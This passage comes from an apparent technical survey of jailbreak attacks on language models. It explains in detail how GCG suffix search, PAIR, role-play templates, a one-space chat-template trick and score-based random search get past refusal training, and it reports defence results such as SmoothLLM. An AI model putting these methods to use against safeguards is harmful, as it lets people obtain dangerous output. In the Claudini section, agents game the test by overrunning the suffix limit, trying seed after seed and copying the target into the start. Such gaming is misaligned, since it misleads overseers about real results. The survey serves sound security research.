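Damage to a suffix matters less if some of its tokens contribute nothing. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) looked for such tokens in suffixes for three models from 2023. The method scales each token's embedding by a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts these weights during the search, with a penalty that pushes them down. It removes tokens whose weight falls below a cut-off, but restores them if the attack gets worse.

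On average, the method removed 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (about two tokens). The largest cut was from 30 tokens to 18. The average ASR stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones, a difference within the margin of error. Punctuation and words such as "the" tended to get low weights.

Most tokens in a GCG suffix therefore seem to contribute something. Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead attribute their curve to a small subset of critical characters, but their fit does not suggest a very small subset, since nearly one swap in three was enough to ruin a suffix. *Mask-GCG* cannot settle the question, because it selects which tokens to drop and keeps optimising the rest, and deleting tokens at random would probably do more harm.

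### Role-play and persuasion

Readable jailbreaks usually survive small edits better than unreadable ones. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a 2023 method, uses one language model to rewrite a request until another model complies, often by adding a story or a persuasive excuse. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's tests, PAIR's attack success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's as the number of changed characters rose, and it levelled off at a higher value.

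*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested SmoothLLM against several families of jailbreak on the same 100 harmful requests, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters swapped. Each cell below gives the ASR without and then with the defence. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but few other tests compare the families side by side.

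| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 80% → 4% | 3% → 0% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 4% |
| PAIR | 69% → 55% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 5% | 34% → 19% |
| Fixed role-play template | 90% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Template plus suffix from random search | 89% → 68% | 90% → 0% | 93% → 4% | 78% → 56% |

On Vicuna, the role-play template lost about a fifth of its successes, while the GCG suffixes lost nearly all of theirs. On GPT-3.5, however, PAIR's prompts almost stopped working, even though they are also readable. Lin, Niu and colleagues found a much smaller fall on the same model, from 56% to 34%, so the result may depend on details of the set-up.

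How fragile a jailbreak is depends on the model as well as on the attack family. The attack that combines a handwritten template with a suffix kept working on Vicuna and GPT-4 when a few characters changed, but largely stopped working on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. A likely reason is that the attack relies mostly on the template for some models and mostly on the suffix for others.

Chao and colleagues reused prompts that attackers had found on the undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for prompts that survive it, so the attack success rates with SmoothLLM are lower limits for such an attacker.

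Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested the same defence on newer models and on attacks without a suffix. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including role-play, hypothetical scenarios and reworded requests, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down their prediction that the ASR would stay at or rise above the undefended level if SmoothLLM's assumption failed.

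The mean ASR was 13.33% without the defence (80 successes in 600 conversations) and 15.17% with it (91 in 600), a difference that chance could easily produce. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts when undefended, and nearly all the successes came from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. With smoothing, Granite's ASR fell from 56% to 49%, which was not statistically significant. Phi-4's rose from 24% to 38%, which was significant (p ≈ 0.03), but this was the largest rise among 30 pairings of a model with a defence, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

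They hypothesize that typing noise leaves a role-play readable but makes the prompt look less like the ones the model learned to refuse, so a model that was already close to complying might do so. One could test this by adding more noise and checking whether the ASR rises further. Smoothing also backfired in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), where it raised the ASR of an attack on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, from 86% to 95%.

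### Why typos leave the meaning alone

The prompt that asks the chatbot to play the detective and give the closing speech would still work after a few typos. Dropping a letter from "detective" and adding one to "speech" changes the tokens for those two words, but the model can still tell what the reader wants because the instruction to play a part and the setting of the closing scene are spread over the whole prompt. Breaking the attack would take enough typos to make the prompt unreadable, and the chatbot could not answer harmless questions with that many typos either.

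In SmoothLLM's terms, the whole prompt is the suffix, and k is larger than the number of edits. Almost every copy then gets the same response as the original, so if the undefended model complies with the original, the vote also comes out as compliance.

Deleting text did not isolate the attack either. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that removes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on the rest. The filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a given prompt, even with half of the tokens removed.

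Larger edits don't necessarily help if they preserve the meaning. Another defence in the audit paraphrases, summarises or translates each copy before the vote, and the mean ASR under it was 16.00%. Edits that damage whole words may do better. Lin, Niu and colleagues found that changing words worked better than changing characters against PAIR, but worse against GCG.

### Families where fragility is only presumed

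The experiments above did not cover optimised images or embeddings, lucky augmentations, many-example prompts, ciphers or rare languages, so the claims below about these families are inferred from how they work.

An attacker can optimise the pixels of an image, or the embeddings themselves, instead of typed characters. A small change is then a little noise on every number. If the boundary is flat and the attack lies a distance d beyond it, the crossing formula also gives the probability that noise of length R undoes the jailbreak, Φ(−d√D/R). This is the same as the probability that the noise would find the jailbreak from a distance d on the other side. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has D = 150,528 numbers, so noise 100 times as long as d would undo the attack only about once in 19,000 draws.

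That changes if the search stops as soon as the model complies, because the attack then lies almost on the boundary and about half of all noise draws push it back across. A little noise could also break an attack inside a small pocket. Rounding an optimised embedding to the nearest real tokens can make the attack fail too.

A lucky augmentation is a random rewriting that happened to work, such as one pattern of capitals out of 500. If the exact pattern matters, changing a few letters will probably break it, as with a suffix. But the pattern may be irrelevant, because the model samples its answers and might have complied with any of the 500 versions by chance. Sending the same version several more times would help separate the two cases. Without that check, a failure after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

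Many-example prompts put dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies, before the request. They should still work with a few wrong characters, because these affect only a few of the examples. Even a typo in every example would leave the pattern of compliance readable.

Whether a request written in a cipher still works after a few characters change depends largely on the type of code. If each letter stands for another letter, one wrong character spoils one letter of the hidden message, and the model can probably guess the word. In codes that pack several letters into a block, such as Base64, an inserted character can shift all the blocks after it and garble the rest of the message. Swaps would do much less harm than insertions in these codes.

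Requests in rare languages rely on meaning rather than exact characters, so they should tolerate typos too. But the model was trained on less text in those languages and may misunderstand a request after fewer typos. It would then give a confused answer instead of a refusal, and a careless judge might count that as a successful jailbreak.

### A single added space

Small random changes can also create a jailbreak. Before a chat model processes a message, software inserts it into a fixed chat template, which marks who is speaking and ends with a label for the model's answer. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) added one space after that label. They discovered the effect through an error in another experiment.

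They tried 100 harmful requests on 14 open models, all released before 2025 and now outdated. Adding the space raised the attack success rate from 3% to 100% on Vicuna 7B, from 1% to 92% on the original Llama 7B and from 21% to 58% on Mistral 7B. It also worked on larger models, raising the rate from 0% to 37% on Qwen2 72B. Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 8B reached only 3%. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no typical refusal phrase, and this rule was right for 74 of the 80 answers they checked by hand.

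The likely cause is the tokenizer. It normally joins a space to the word that follows, so a space rarely appears as a token of its own. In 10,000 tokenized samples of web text, lone spaces came mostly before numbers. A lone space at the start of an answer may therefore lead a model to begin a numbered list, which makes a refusal unlikely. Adding the space raised the share of Vicuna's answers that began with a number from 0% to 82%. This explanation is incomplete, because the original Llama was also highly vulnerable but did not start its answers with numbers.

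A training experiment suggests that models can learn to handle the space. Lin, Brown and colleagues trained one copy of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions and another on the same instructions with a space in front of each answer. The space had an ASR of 99% on the first copy but only 23% on the second, where other punctuation marks still worked.

A tester who put random typos into the user's message would never find this jailbreak, because the template lies outside the message. Trying random punctuation at the end of the template would have revealed it within a few attempts, without gradients or scores. Lin, Brown and colleagues also searched for a single effective token with GCG, a gradient-based method, but most of the tokens it found worked less well than the punctuation they had tried by hand.

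## How do gradients lead to a narrow jailbreak?

A suffix that stops working when a few characters change is almost impossible to guess, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) can often find one within a few hundred steps. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on models that are now outdated. GCG needs white-box access because every step starts by computing a gradient through the whole model. It uses the gradient only to pick candidate tokens, then runs the model on a sample of them to find out which ones help.

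### A target for the opening words

The library's chatbot either names the murderer or it doesn't, and a search can't learn much from a long series of plain refusals. GCG therefore scores a suffix by how likely the model is to open its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, the murderer is". If the phrase consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H, and x is the prompt with its suffix, the loss is

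L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x),

where p is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the ones before it. A probability of 0.25% gives a loss of 6.0, and a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7.

The target phrase stops before the name, so the attacker doesn't need to know the answer. Zou and colleagues didn't use a complete answer as the target because many different answers would be acceptable. A target of just "Sure" would be too loose, because a suffix that told the chatbot to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. Repeating the request in the target phrase keeps the answer on topic.

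A low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of answers that begin with the target phrase and then refuse, much as the chatbot might write "Sure, the murderer is someone I can't reveal." Other answers seem to comply but contain nothing harmful. The paper's method adds penalties to the loss for both kinds of answer.

### Estimating every swap at once

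The token at each input position can be written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The embedding at that position is the sum of all the tokens' embeddings, each multiplied by its entry. The loss is therefore also defined for mixtures, such as half of one token and half of another. Nobody can type a mixture, but allowing mixtures makes it possible to take the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries.

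Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, and let e_v be the embedding of token v. The gradient for v's one-hot entry is then g_v = G · e_v. Replacing the current token c with v changes the loss by approximately

G · (e_v − e_c) = g_v − g_c.

One backward calculation through the model gives this estimate for every one-token change to a 20-token suffix, about 640,000 in all. Each step of GCG uses the estimates as follows:

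1. For each position, it lists the tokens with the lowest g_v.
2. It draws a batch of swaps at random from these lists, across all positions.
3. It runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes the exact loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The published algorithm keeps the best suffix in the batch even if it is worse than the previous one, so the loss can rise.

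Zou and colleagues listed 256 candidate tokens for each position and tested 512 swaps at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 exact evaluations. Testing all neighbours at every step would have required 320 million. GCG evaluated fewer than one in 10^84 of the roughly 10^90 possible suffixes.

In one test, the attack had to make a model output a given harmful string word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna 7B and 57% with Llama 2 7B. An older method, AutoPrompt, succeeded on 25% and 3% with the same number of evaluations. Both methods use gradients to shortlist tokens, but AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. The difference in results comes from a seemingly minor change, which is that GCG can take the best swap it finds at any of the 20 positions.

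### A vocabulary of six words

Suppose the vocabulary has six words, each embedding has two numbers, and the search is replacing one word of the suffix. The current word is "salt", with embedding (0, 0). Suppose also that a word with embedding (x, y) at this position gives a loss of

L = 6 − x − 2y + x²/4 + y²/2.

The gradient at "salt" is (−1, −2), so the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 2). The estimate keeps only the first three terms of the formula because a gradient doesn't measure curvature.

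| Word | Embedding | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Alignment with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (5, 0) | 1.0 | 7.25 | 0.45 |
| fern | (1, 1.5) | 2.0 | 3.38 | 0.99 |
| seven | (2, 0.5) | 3.0 | 4.13 | 0.65 |
| grey | (−1, 1) | 5.0 | 5.75 | 0.32 |
| the | (0, −1) | 8.0 | 8.50 | −0.89 |

The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the swap and the direction (1, 2), which is 1 for a perfect match. The gradient ranks "lamp" first, but "lamp" would raise the loss from 6 to 7.25. It is so far from "salt" that the curved terms, which are negligible for a tiny step, outweigh the linear term. The other four estimates are also wrong, but in the right order. With a shortlist of two words, GCG would test "lamp" and "fern" and keep "fern", which raises the probability of the target phrase from 0.25% to 3.4%. With a shortlist of one, it would take "lamp" and make the suffix worse.

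The gradient therefore only has to put some good swaps on the shortlist, because the exact check can then pick out the best of those it tests. A good swap that the gradient ranks too low is never tested.

Xu and colleagues trace mistakes like the one with "lamp" to the dot product, which multiplies the length of a swap by its alignment with the downhill direction, so a long, badly aligned swap can outrank a short, well-aligned one. TAO-Attack first shortlists tokens by alignment alone, then favours longer swaps among them. In the example, it would put "fern" first. Even a perfectly aligned swap can still overshoot if the token is too far away.

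On Llama 2 7B, TAO-Attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, against 54% for GCG. The change of ranking can't account for all of the improvement, since TAO-Attack also uses a different loss. Another variant of GCG, which uses different target phrases and can change several tokens at a time, also reached 100%.

The estimate g_v − g_c can also show which positions are worth changing. GCG ignores g_c because it is the same for every candidate at a given position, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But g_c differs between positions, and the estimated drop in loss is larger when a swap removes a token with a high g_c. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the winning swaps had mostly replaced tokens whose own gradient was positive. Trying only those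 positions, and changing several at once, raised the ASR on Llama 2 from 54% to 74% and made the search up to one and a half times as fast.

### Why embeddings are easier than tokens

An attacker who can enter arbitrary vectors isn't limited to a list of words. In the example, they could move from (0, 0) to (2, 2), where the loss is 3.0, lower than for any of the six words. In general, the best suffix of arbitrary vectors is at least as good as the best suffix of tokens, because every string of tokens is also a point in embedding space.

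A jailbreak made of continuous embeddings is also easier to find than one made of tokens. An attacker can slightly shift all 81,920 numbers in the embeddings of a 20-token suffix at once. The gradient's linear estimate is accurate for small shifts, and the many tiny improvements add up. A token swap changes one position at a time by a fixed and often large amount, and the estimate is poor for large changes.

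LeVi and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on Llama 2 7B. The embedding attack succeeded on all 50 test requests, with a median of 14.5 steps. GCG succeeded on half, with a median of 185 steps. They let GCG test only 16 swaps per step instead of the usual 512, which exaggerates the gap. However, the embedding attack had to meet a stricter test, because it had to make the model produce the exact target phrase, while GCG only had to get a response without typical words of refusal.

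Zou and colleagues tested two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, which search over continuous values and convert the result to tokens. Neither produced any of the exact strings on either model. Continuous methods have improved since then. One of the strongest optimisers in *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, derives from a method that starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token.

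### Many short searches instead of a long one

A search that changes one token at a time can reach a local minimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though a much better one exists. Running more steps then helps little.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, compared two ways of spending 500 updates on a suffix meant to work for many requests. Ordinary GCG makes all the updates in one run. Their method makes ten runs of 30 updates each, then continues the four most promising suffixes for another 50 each. On Llama 2 7B, their method raised the attack success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% and cut the time from 471 to 195 minutes. They attribute the time saving to the staged search, but staging alone doesn't obviously explain it, because both methods made the same number of updates.

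Part of the improvement came from selecting suffixes better. The average loss over all training requests is a poor guide, because a request that the suffix already jailbreaks can still have some loss, which the search keeps reducing. Xiao and colleagues also selected suffixes by the loss on the hardest half of the requests and by the number of requests with a low loss. When they used these extra measures at only one of the method's two selection points, the ASR was 55.0% or 65.2%, depending on the point.

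With the total fixed at 500 updates, results often peaked at around ten runs, presumably because more runs leave too few updates for the promising suffixes. The absolute figures are hard to compare with other work because the prompt also contained an instruction about how to begin the answer. A second set of results, which started from another model, deserves less trust because a note under the table describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

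Spreading the updates over more runs helps the attacker, which suggests that runs can get stuck in many places, some much better than others, and that the first few dozen steps largely determine which one a run reaches. If all runs led to the same small region, it would hardly matter how the attacker divided the updates.

### Optimisers written by AI agents

*Claudini* automated the design of the search algorithm. An agent, in most experiments Claude Opus 4.6, had access to more than 30 published attack methods and their results. It repeatedly wrote a new optimiser to search for attack strings, tested it within a fixed amount of computation and used the outcome to write the next one.

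The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its optimisers on a single harmful query. On 40 new queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best optimiser succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. The existing methods had reached a lower loss on the development query but did worse on the new ones.

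The second experiment used small, unrelated models and random strings of tokens as targets, so an optimiser couldn't exploit the meaning of a particular phrase. The best optimisers also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document that override the user's). Two agents wrote optimisers that succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method reached 82%, even after automated tuning of its settings.

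Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. Claude's best loss on one model was 2.12 without the library of earlier methods and 0.12 with it. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local minima, which fits the evidence that breadth helps.

The agents also exploited flaws in the test. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit and to try one random seed after another. These changes lowered the loss on the development query but didn't help on new queries. GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target string into the starting suffix.

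Rankings of optimisers also depend heavily on the set-up. TAO-Attack scored 100% on Llama 2 but only 30% on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. A failed attack may therefore reflect the optimiser more than the model. *Claudini* recommends that developers test any new defence against agents that write attacks specifically for it.

### Closing the gap between refusing and agreeing

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, replace the target phrase with a simpler measure. They compare the model's scores for two possible first tokens of the answer, one typical of refusals and one typical of agreement. For the state h of the model after the prompt, the gap is

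Δ(h) = logit of refusal − logit of agreement.

Suppose the chatbot gives the token for "Sorry" a logit of 14 and the token for "Sure" a logit of 9. The gap is 5, so "Sorry" is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as "Sure". If three added tokens reduce the gap by 2.5, 1.5 and 1.2, the total reduction is 5.2, which makes "Sure" slightly more likely than "Sorry".

The basic search needs no gradients. It considers only tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability after the prompt. It adds each one in turn, runs the model forward once and scores the token by how much the gap shrinks, with two corrections that approximate the effects of safety training. Then it joins the highest-scoring tokens until their scores add up to the original gap. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ten tokens or fewer were typically enough.

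Adding up the scores is also a linear estimate, though it uses no gradient. The search measures each token's effect immediately after the prompt, but most tokens in the finished suffix follow other added tokens, where their effect may differ. Li and Liu still report a one-shot ASR of 80% to 100% on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They found the suffixes on the smallest models of each family and reused them on the larger ones. The figures combine several suffixes from two versions of the search, and a language model judged success by whether the answer was affirmative throughout.

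Closing the gap does not guarantee a jailbreak, because the gap concerns only the first token, and Xu and colleagues showed that an answer can begin with agreement and still end in refusal. Li and Liu's treatment of closing the gap as both necessary and sufficient is therefore too strong. But if the gap is a fair measure of the distance to the decision boundary, a few fairly ordinary tokens can cover that distance when they all push in the same direction.

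### What a suffix changes inside the model

The logit gap is measured at the end of the model's computation. The refusal direction describes a similar contrast in earlier layers. It is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 prompts of each kind to compute this difference at every layer, for each of the template tokens that follow the user's message. Of these vectors, they chose the one that best controlled refusal on further examples while changing little else, denoted r.

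The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier. With r added to its activations at one layer, Gemma 7B refused even to list three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation x with

x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This deletes the part of x that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest alone.

On Qwen 7B, removing the direction gave an ASR of 79.2%, about the same as the 79.5% for GCG suffixes optimised separately for each request. On Llama 2 7B it gave 79.9%, but only 22.6% when the model received its default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety rules. Refusal in that model evidently depends on more than one fixed direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same procedure on the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checks the direction by adding and removing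 it.

Other work finds that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals into 11 categories, such as those on safety grounds and those because the request is unclear, and finds a different direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off, in which fewer refusals of harmless requests come with fewer refusals of harmful ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found whole cones of directions that could control refusal. The other found a separate direction for whether a request is harmful, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. If many directions weaken refusal, an attacker has a wider target than if only one did.

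Arditi and colleagues conclude that adversarial suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern. For each model, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the alignment between the activations and the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

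### Which suffixes work on other requests

Ball and colleagues wanted to know why a suffix optimised for one request sometimes breaks others. They measured three quantities:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the activation of the plain request extends along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is how much the suffix reduces that extent.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

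Suppose the refusal direction points east and has length 1, and the activation of the reader's question is 8 units east of the origin. If a suffix moves the activation to a point 3 units east and 4 units north of the origin, the connectivity is 8, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

They used 100 harmful requests and four open models, all released before 2025. For the two smallest models, they ran GCG 100 times per request, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each model. For the other two, they used one existing suffix per request. They then fitted a separate statistical model for each quantity. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a successful transfer changed when that quantity rose by one standard deviation.

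| Quantity | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| Suffix push | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.95 |
| Orthogonal shift | 2.6 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 1.3 |

A larger push and a larger orthogonal shift generally went with more transfer, while high connectivity usually went with slightly less. Vicuna was the exception for push, but even there push had a clear positive effect when Ball and colleagues put all three quantities into one statistical model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one made little difference.

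Even together, the three quantities left most of the variation unexplained. The statistical models that combined them scored between 0.07 and 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The analysis of the smaller models covered 800,000 pairs of a request and a suffix, but many pairs share a request or a suffix, so the results are less certain than they would be with 800,000 independent pairs.

To test whether push causes transfer, Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to GCG's loss, generated new suffixes for 20 requests to Llama 3.2, and tried every suffix on every request. With ordinary GCG, 552 of 40,000 suffix-request pairs succeeded (1.4%). The best of six reward strengths raised this to 855 (2.1%), but the two highest strengths produced fewer than 552 successes. In a smaller test, rewarding orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. Push therefore seems to contribute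 to transfer, but most of these suffixes still failed on most requests.

Starting a new search from a suffix that already works on another request can also make the search faster and more likely to succeed. LeVi and colleagues ran GCG on 25 requests and kept the resulting suffixes. For each new request, they measured the loss with every stored suffix and started from the one with the lowest loss. With this start, GCG jailbroke Llama 2 on all 50 test requests, in a median of two steps. Starting from a random one of the 25 stored suffixes gave an ASR of 78% and a median of 122 steps, while the standard start gave 50% and 185 steps.

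The proposed explanation for the gain is that different requests share compliance directions, so the stored suffixes have already moved the activations part of the way. The first-step loss predicted the number of steps only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.46. The method does much of the search computation in advance, on the first 25 requests, rather than eliminating it.

### Does transfer rule out isolated pockets?

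A suffix optimised on some requests can also work on others, which would be surprising if each request had its own isolated pocket. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them on Vicuna 7B and 84% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 56% on Llama 2 for suffixes optimised separately for each request. In the comparison by Arditi and colleagues, the shared suffix did worse than separate ones, at 20.0% against 34.5%, but it still succeeded more than half as often. These results are hard to explain unless the model's responses to different requests change in a similar way.

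Transfer between models is a stronger test, because the models differ in their weights and often in their tokenizers. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and related open models, then tried them on commercial models. When an attack counted as successful if any one of several suffixes worked, the attack success rate (ASR) was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. They suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

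Suffixes transferred less well when Li and colleagues repeated the test in 2024. Those optimised on Vicuna had an ASR of 76% on Vicuna itself, but 10% on GPT-3.5, 1% on GPT-4o and 0% on Llama 2. Xiao and colleagues report much higher transfer in 2026, including an ASR of 56.7% on a Gemini 2.5 model, although their instruction about how to begin the answer may account for some of the transfer.

A fully optimised suffix may be narrower than an earlier version of it. In one experiment by Zou and colleagues, transfer to other models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the original models kept falling slowly. The early steps apparently found something the models had in common, and the later ones fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the original models.

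Because the rates are low, transfer can't rule out pockets altogether. In the test on Llama 3.2, a suffix worked on average for about one request in 70. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. One would expect this if suffixes push in a broadly useful direction and some requests need a stronger push than others, but not if each search ended in a pocket specific to its own request.

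A compliance region can be broad in activation space and still contain few short strings. This would explain how GCG suffixes can transfer and still be fragile. A typo changes the suffix's tokens, and the new tokens may no longer push against refusal, so the activation moves back to the side where the model refuses. The fragility would then come from how the model turns text into activations, even though the compliance region is large. One could test this by changing a suffix one character at a time and measuring how much of its push against refusal remains. If the model stopped complying while the push stayed nearly the same, a small compliance region would be the better explanation.

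## How can a search succeed without gradients?

An attacker who can't compute gradients can use random search, which proposes changes at random instead of from GCG's shortlist of token swaps and keeps those that improve a score. A local random probe may propose the same changes, but it starts from the original prompt every time, so it can't build on a change that almost worked.

### Ten small steps or one large one

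Suppose the library's chatbot names the murderer only after ten particular changes to the reader's question, and a random try has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one. If the reader can tell when a change has helped, they can keep it and look for the next. Each change then takes 100 tries on average, so all ten take about 1,000. A reader who starts over each time needs all ten changes in a single try, which has a probability of (1/100)^10. That takes 10^20 tries on average, or about three billion years at a thousand tries a second.

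Both readers make equally random changes, and keeping the good ones helps only because the score shows partial progress. If the score rose only when two changes were both in place, the reader who keeps good changes would have to find five pairs at 10,000 tries each, or 50,000 tries in all. If it rose only after every fifth change, the search would take 20 billion tries. If it rose only when the chatbot gave the name, the search would take 10^20 tries, no better than starting over each time. The example also assumes that a new change never spoils an earlier one, which isn't always true of tokens.

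The contrast is even larger for the flat boundary from earlier, where the prompt of 20 tokens and 81,920 numbers is at distance r from the boundary. Noise of length r has a chance below 10^−17,000 of crossing it. Suppose the attacker instead repeatedly adds noise of length r, checks whether the prompt has moved closer to the boundary, and undoes the step if it hasn't. About half of the steps bring the prompt closer, by 0.8r/286 on average. Counting the undone steps, the average gain per try is 0.4r/286, so the prompt reaches the boundary after about 720 tries.

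By then the prompt is about 19r from where it started, because each kept step also moves it sideways, and these moves only partly cancel. Steps a tenth as long would take ten times as many tries but leave the prompt only about 6r away. With either step length, the score must be precise enough to show very small gains.

### A search on one probability

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, ran a random search on text. The models they attacked are all outdated, so their results are history. The search needs score access, but only to the probabilities for the first token of the answer:

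1. It places the request in a handwritten template that urges the model to agree, and adds a suffix of 25 tokens.
2. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
3. It reads off the log-probability that the answer begins with a word of agreement, such as "Sure".
4. It keeps the change if this number has risen, undoes it otherwise, and goes back to step 2.

For difficult requests, the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. LeVi and colleagues did much the same with their stored GCG suffixes. The table shows how much each part of the attack contributed on three open models, measured on 50 harmful requests.

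| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and reused suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was also 100% on Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini, Nemotron-4 340B, the two larger Llama 2 models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and R2D2. It was 96% on GPT-4 Turbo.

The search was not responsible for all of these successes. GPT-3.5 complied with every request when given the template alone. The standard template failed completely on GPT-4o, and searching from it hardly helped, but a template written for GPT-4o raised the attack success rate to 72% before any search began. Attacks on Claude models also reached 100%, but Anthropic didn't reveal the models' probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues reused a suffix found on GPT-4 or wrote the opening words of Claude's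 answer themselves, which its interface allowed at the time.

A 100% success rate also depends on the requests and the judge. In the comparison of defences described earlier, Chao and colleagues measured success rates between 78% and 93% for this attack on four undefended models.

Still, the search was quick, given that even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^112 suffixes of 25 tokens. Most requests took fewer than 200 tries when the search began from a reused suffix, and fewer than one in ten took as many as 4,000. On Llama 3 8B, 4,000 tries took 21 minutes on a single graphics processor. GCG would have run the model more than 4,000 times in its first eight steps.

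### What the template does for the search

OpenAI revealed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If "Sure" was not among them, the search had no score for comparing suffixes. Andriushchenko and colleagues could usually write a prompt template that put "Sure" on the list. This brought the model closer to agreeing and made further progress measurable.

The scores were noisy as well. GPT-4 Turbo's log-probabilities varied even when the same query was sent 1,000 times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. This noise can make a useless change look like an improvement. If the search then keeps the inflated score as the one to beat, it will reject real improvements that score slightly lower. The noise made the search less effective on GPT models, though it usually succeeded eventually.

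The success of a random search also depends on which tokens it proposes. In a 2024 competition, contestants had to recover secret strings that researchers had planted in five copies of Llama 2, one per copy. Each string made its model comply with any request. With a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible strings of five tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that training on the secret strings must have shifted the embeddings of their tokens, so they compared embeddings between models to find the ones that had moved most. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens each, or fewer than a billion possible strings. Random search on the reduced list won the competition.

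### Why longer suffixes did not help

In searches on Gemma 7B with 1,000 tries per run, suffixes of 25 tokens did best. Longer suffixes reached a lower probability of "Sure" on average, even though they gave the search more tokens to adjust.

The limited number of tries can't easily explain why the longer suffix didn't outperform the shorter one. In the simple model from earlier, each token adds an independent amount to a compliance score, with a standard deviation of 1. If every try changes one token, 1,000 tries allow about 40 for each of 25 positions. The best of 40 tokens adds about 2.2, for a total of 54. With 60 positions, there are only about 17 tries for each and the best adds about 1.8, but the total is 108, so the longer suffix should do much better. The actual result suggests that tokens interfere with each other in a real language model, so a change that helps at one position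 can spoil the effect of another. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise attribute the result to a complex landscape of scores.

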